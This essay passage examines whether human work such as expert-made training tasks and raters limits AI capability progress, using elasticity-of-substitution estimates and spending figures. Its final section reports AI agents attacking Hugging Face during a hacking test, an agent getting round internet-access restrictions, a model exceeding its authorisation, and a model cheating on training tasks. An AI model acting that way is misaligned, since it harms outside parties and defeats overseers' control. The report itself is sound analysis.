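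Much of capability research resembles this task, but not all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. On a test of reproducing research results, models' scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Someone who reproduces a result can compare it with the original. Open-ended research has no original to compare with, and Kirgis and colleagues had to grade the two AI-written papers themselves. Carlsmith's contrast is therefore one of degree. Capability and safety research both include some work that a program can score and some that only experts can judge, but capability researchers can make a good deal of progress on the first kind alone.

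The table compares each use of people in safety research with the nearest work on capability.

| What people do | Can developers buy it? | Can they reuse it? | Can a program or model take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety:** label harmful answers | Yes, quickly | Yes, as written rules and training data | Mostly, but people write the rules and check samples |
| **Capability:** rank helpful answers | Yes, quickly | Yes, through a reward model | Mostly, for everyday answers |
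| **Safety:** take part in experiments | Participants yes, but experienced trial staff are scarce | Some results, but rarely the participants | Measurement yes, participants no |
| **Capability:** give feedback as users | Mostly free | Yes, though approval ratings go out of date | Partly, with regular human checks |
| **Safety:** decide a model's values | Opinions yes, consent no | Until people change their minds | Prediction perhaps, consent no |
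| **Capability:** say what a product should do | Customers say so for their own benefit | Until their needs change | Partly, from records of use |
| **Safety:** judge alignment research | Slowly, because few people are qualified | Tests yes, judgements of new ideas hardly | Yes for failures with good tests, not yet for the rest |
| **Capability:** judge capability research | Slowly for open-ended work | Tests yes, judgements of new ideas hardly | Yes where the score is close to the goal, not yet for open-ended work |

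## Whether the spending shows that people limit progress

Capability researchers can do a lot with automatic scores, yet their employers still spend heavily on human work. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (not the Patel who writes with Kourabi), thinks human expertise underlies most recent progress and takes the spending as evidence. He debated this with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel cited a press report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a start-up that builds AI training environments. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, so by the same reasoning computing matters far more. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5 per cent of GDP, but the economy would halt without it.

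Both replies are sound. High spending on an input doesn't prove that it limits progress, because an alternative may be nearly as good. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) applies this to RL environments, arguing that a developer that puts more effort into them takes it from other work that was probably not much worse. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on environments, and the next best use of the money would have produced nine tenths as much progress. If it couldn't buy environments, it would lose only a tenth of that progress. Low spending doesn't rule out a bottleneck either, since the market price of an input can be far less than what the buyer would lose without it.

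### What a share of spending can show

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) connects spending to dependence more exactly. If a company minimizes its costs, and doubling every input would double its output, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of that input. For example, if 5 per cent of spending goes to people, 1 per cent more human work brings 0.05 per cent more progress. This holds only for small changes. The effect of a large change depends on how well computing can replace human work.

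Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution, s. When human work becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to computing, the developer uses about s per cent less of it relative to computing. The ratio of the two quantities therefore varies with (human price ÷ compute price)^(−s). Multiplying by the price ratio turns quantities into spending:

human spending ÷ compute spending = k × (human price ÷ compute price)^(1 − s),

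where k reflects how useful each input is with current training methods.

Suppose that people account for 5 per cent of spending and compute for the other 95, and that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as cheaper chips, becomes ten times cheaper. If s is 0.5, the ratio of spending on people to spending on compute is multiplied by the square root of ten, and people's share rises to about 14 per cent. If s is 1, their share stays at 5 per cent. If s is 2, the ratio falls to a tenth of what it was, and their share drops to about 0.5 per cent. People's share rises when they are hard to replace because the developer can't make much use of cheaper compute without more human work.

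The same assumptions give the effect of a large change. If H and C are the amounts of human work and computing relative to today's, then progress relative to today's is

[0.05 × H^((s − 1)/s) + 0.95 × C^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1)),

or H^0.05 × C^0.95 when s = 1. People take 5 per cent of spending today in every column of this table:

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's share after compute becomes ten times cheaper | 14% | 5% | 0.5% |
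| Progress lost without three quarters of the human work | 13% | 7% | 5% |
| Progress lost without any human work | all | all | 10% |
| Progress with 1,000 times the computing and no more human work | 20 times | 700 times | 900 times |

Only the first column shows a strict bottleneck. When s is 0.5, no amount of computing can raise progress more than twentyfold unless human work increases too.

Greenblatt said in the debate that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data, which would leave a quarter of it, would not make a huge difference. His claim fits all three columns. Patel's comparison with oil, which is about losing the whole input, fits the first two, so both men could be right about the cases they had in mind. But the constant elasticity is only a convenient assumption, and the figures for losing all human work are the least reliable because nobody has observed anything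 like it.

### Which pattern the spending fits

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of s. OpenAI's data spending is about 11 per cent of its forecast training costs for 2025 and 8 per cent for 2026. The estimate also depends on how fast effective compute gets cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If experts' pay stayed the same and nothing else changed, OpenAI's figures imply that s is about 1.3. Mercor's revenue, growing 3.4-fold a year while developers' computing bills grow three- to fourfold, implies a value between about 0.9 and 1.15.

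These estimates lie on both sides of 1, the value that separates the two patterns, and would be closer to 1 if the price of compute fell faster. They also depend on k staying fixed, which is unlikely. The value of k rose when developers expanded RL and needed more tasks, and fell when they learned to generate tasks by machine, which took less human work per task. Spending alone can't separate the effect of s from changes in k. If people's share stays at 5 per cent while compute becomes ten times cheaper, s could be 1 with no change in k, 2 with a tenfold rise in k, or 0.5 with a fall in k of about two thirds.

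Better data might show whether people limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research spending that goes to each input, including data, among the largest unknowns that AI companies could resolve. They also report that two economists, Whitfill and Wu, tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well computing for experiments can replace researchers. The result was inconclusive, even though researchers' pay is easier to estimate from outside than the cost of expert-made tasks. An inexpensive alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A developer could ask the same about twice the expert-made tasks. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the authors say they don't find the evidence for a bottleneck in data, computing or experiments overwhelming.

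This reasoning assumes that developers can buy as much human work as they want at the going price. If good tasks were so scarce that vendors had to turn customers away, a developer might pay $1,000 for a task worth $10,000 to it, and its spending would understate how much it depends on human work. Such a shortage should also raise experts' pay. Mercor's forecast that its contractors will receive a shrinking share of each dollar suggests there is no such shortage, though a vendor seeking investment has reason to forecast high margins.

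### The argument that tasks and computing go together

Mechanize makes the opposite case, that tasks are poor value when they are cheap. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start with the cost of using a task. When they wrote, in August 2025, a rollout on a frontier task took about 100,000 tokens. They expected half a million a year later, because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. The list price of output from Grok 4, a model from xAI, was $15 per million tokens. With 64 rollouts per task, one training run would cost

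500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 = $480 per task,

and five runs would cost $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer that spends too little on one wastes much of what it spends on the other. Buying a $100 task would save little and put $2,400 of computing at risk. They predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and rely less on generated tasks and cheap contractors.

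Mechanize sells environments, so it would gain if developers believed this. List prices also exceed a developer's own costs. If the computing cost a third of the list price, the five runs would come to $800. Erdil and colleagues defend the list price as an opportunity cost, since the developer could have sold the same computing to customers. That is reasonable when customers want more computing than the developer can supply, but not when the chips would otherwise sit idle.

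Even if tasks and computing are complements, a developer shouldn't necessarily spend similar amounts on both. In the example with s = 0.5, they are strong complements, yet people account for only 5 per cent of spending. Against $2,400 of computing, that would be about $126 per task, close to the price that Erdil and colleagues call too low. To support that claim, they would have to show how much worse a model becomes when it trains on $100 tasks, which their article doesn't measure.

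Redwood Research also thinks it could make sense for spending on an environment to be of the same order of magnitude as spending on the compute to train on it, but its estimate of that compute is much lower than Mechanize's. It assumes that each long rollout costs $0.10 to $1, compared with Mechanize's $7.50. With 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, the total is $10 to $1,000. A commenter on Redwood's post thought this estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, because a developer would want about 100 training steps with about 100 rollouts in each, or 10,000 in all. But that seems to count the rollouts for a whole run, not for one task. Reflection's run averaged about 100 rollouts per task, at the bottom of Redwood's range. The cost per rollout is harder to settle, since it depends on how many of a developer's tasks are long.

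The prices reported since then support only part of the forecast. Barber and Denain's usual range of $200 to $2,000 is mostly below "a few thousand dollars", although they did their interviews less than a year after the forecast. Foody's $2,000 for a complex legal task comes closer. Developers that publish their methods also still use machine-generated tasks. Reflection trained on nearly a million tasks, many of them made by machine. At $2,000 each, they would have cost almost $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic may buy a more expensive mix of tasks.

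Good tasks needn't be expensive, and the forecast may have been wrong because it assumed they were. Greenblatt thinks RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to build and AI models do much of the building. If so, a developer can improve its tasks to keep pace with its computing power without paying for many more hours of expert work.

### Whether better algorithms are really better data

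The estimates of s treated falling compute requirements as separate from human work, but they may not be. Forecasters usually credit progress to computing first and call the rest "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this term a bit of a misnomer because it also covers better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for a large part of that remainder. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2 from 2023 with almost the same architecture and training set-up. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training set, which is larger and much closer to the skills that developers test.

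Millidge includes paid expertise in this. He describes billions of dollars going to people with doctorates and medical degrees for questions, answers and examples of reasoning. He compares this practice with the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers coded specialists' knowledge. He says he has no detailed evidence and is arguing from experience in the field. To test the claim, he suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

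Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment on small models. It combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, and replacing the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains overlap, so together they made training about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying them would give.

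This supports Millidge on the first stage of training, but not on the importance of paid experts. The newer collections contain more of the web and use better filters, and the experiment didn't test expert-made data. Greenblatt had made this distinction in the debate, arguing that moving from an older web collection to a better filtered one is closer to an algorithmic improvement, because researchers can find it by running experiments on chips, without commissioning anything from experts.

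The ratio of data gains to recipe gains may also differ for frontier models. Small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, while some improvements in model design help only at large scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that these scale-dependent improvements account for most of the past decade's efficiency gains in the first stage of training. Apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be largely a result of increased computing. Neither study covers RL on tasks, where developers now use most of the experts they pay. Millidge's claim about experts is plausible, but no one has yet run his test on that stage, with and without the expert-made tasks.

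### What buying skills one at a time implies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes developers' purchases as a sign that they expect models to go on generalizing poorly. Developers pay an industry to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do. If they can't, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work completely, is not imminent.

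Patel considers two replies. The first is that developers only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has occupied researchers for most of a century. He adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so this plan wouldn't explain why developers buy tasks that teach it. The second is that teaching a skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but points out that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company.

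His inference from the purchases is weaker than these answers. A developer that sells a model to banks this year could sensibly buy Excel training for it even if the developer expected to have a model that learns on the job by 2028, provided the training paid for itself before then. The purchases therefore imply that models learn poorly on the job now, which few people dispute, but not how long developers expect this to last.

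Greenblatt answered in the debate that skills transfer. He believes that most training tasks are quite unlike the work people give the finished models, and that the models have still improved a great deal, even in fields where answers are hard to check. He expects that if developers trained a model in many environments where it had to work out an unfamiliar situation quickly, it could learn an engineer's job at a chip factory without having practised that job. Patel doubted that such training would prepare a model to run Google or to persuade a president. Both men regarded the amount of transfer as an open empirical question, and Patel wrote afterwards that Greenblatt had made a fairly good case for rapid progress.

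Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, is closer to Patel's original view. He argues that improving data basically means hiring skilled people, that developers can't expand this much faster than they already do, and that this process can't become a runaway loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers this kind of objection in detail. Today's developers improve their data by drawing on human experts' knowledge, which runs out as a source once models surpass the experts. Models must then produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about each one for longer, which uses scarce computing power.

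Forethought expects poor data to slow progress without preventing it from speeding up. If successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress still accelerates, but only if the percentage delay stays about the same at every step. Forethought gives reasons to expect this, but no measurements.

Its argument also starts from AI systems that already match people at AI research. Forethought considers a data bottleneck plausible before that point, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little material that demonstrates good research judgement. Developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most of what researchers do. Forethought therefore disagrees with Ruthenis more about the long run than about the present.

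Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility. AI could speed up work on algorithms, where a program can check the results, while a lack of data holds back its progress on the skills that matter to the wider economy. People would then limit progress in some fields long after they had stopped limiting it in others.

### What delayed developers in 2026

Delays are more direct evidence of a bottleneck than spending, because they can show what a developer was waiting for. For chips, the evidence is the high price Anthropic paid for short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026. A company pays extra when it needs computing sooner than its existing contracts can supply, though Anthropic may have needed the capacity to serve customers as much as to train models. Electrical power is more of a future concern, and Cunningham and colleagues name it, along with capital,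 as a possible limit on the growth of computing.

Low-quality tasks create extra work for developers, but they don't necessarily stop a training run. Reflection removed tasks as its model found ways to cheat on them, and the run still finished in four weeks. Mistakes in large runs can be more serious. Redwood Research notes that developers get only one or a few attempts at their largest scale, often on new equipment, and frequently lose efficiency. Patel said that diagnosing problems in such a run seems to depend on the judgement of extremely few people, and he guessed that Google DeepMind was having this trouble in August 2026. If he is right about the skill involved, data vendors can't relieve this bottleneck, because these people are senior researchers on a developer's own staff.

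The best-documented interruptions of the year were for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on RL training meant for deployment of its latest models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability.

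OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

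None of these accounts gives a shortage of experts to write tasks, people to rate answers or volunteers for experiments as a reason for the pauses. The models' behaviour caused them, and the developers were waiting for investigations and better controls. That work also needs people, mainly security engineers and safety researchers. OpenAI might have resumed sooner with more of them, but it has not said so, and it may have spent some of the time deciding what would be safe enough.

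Studies with human participants are slow, but developers seldom wait for them. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 without uplift trials, and developers kept releasing new frontier models during Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. When such a study would take too long, a developer usually releases its model on schedule and knows less about what people could do with it.
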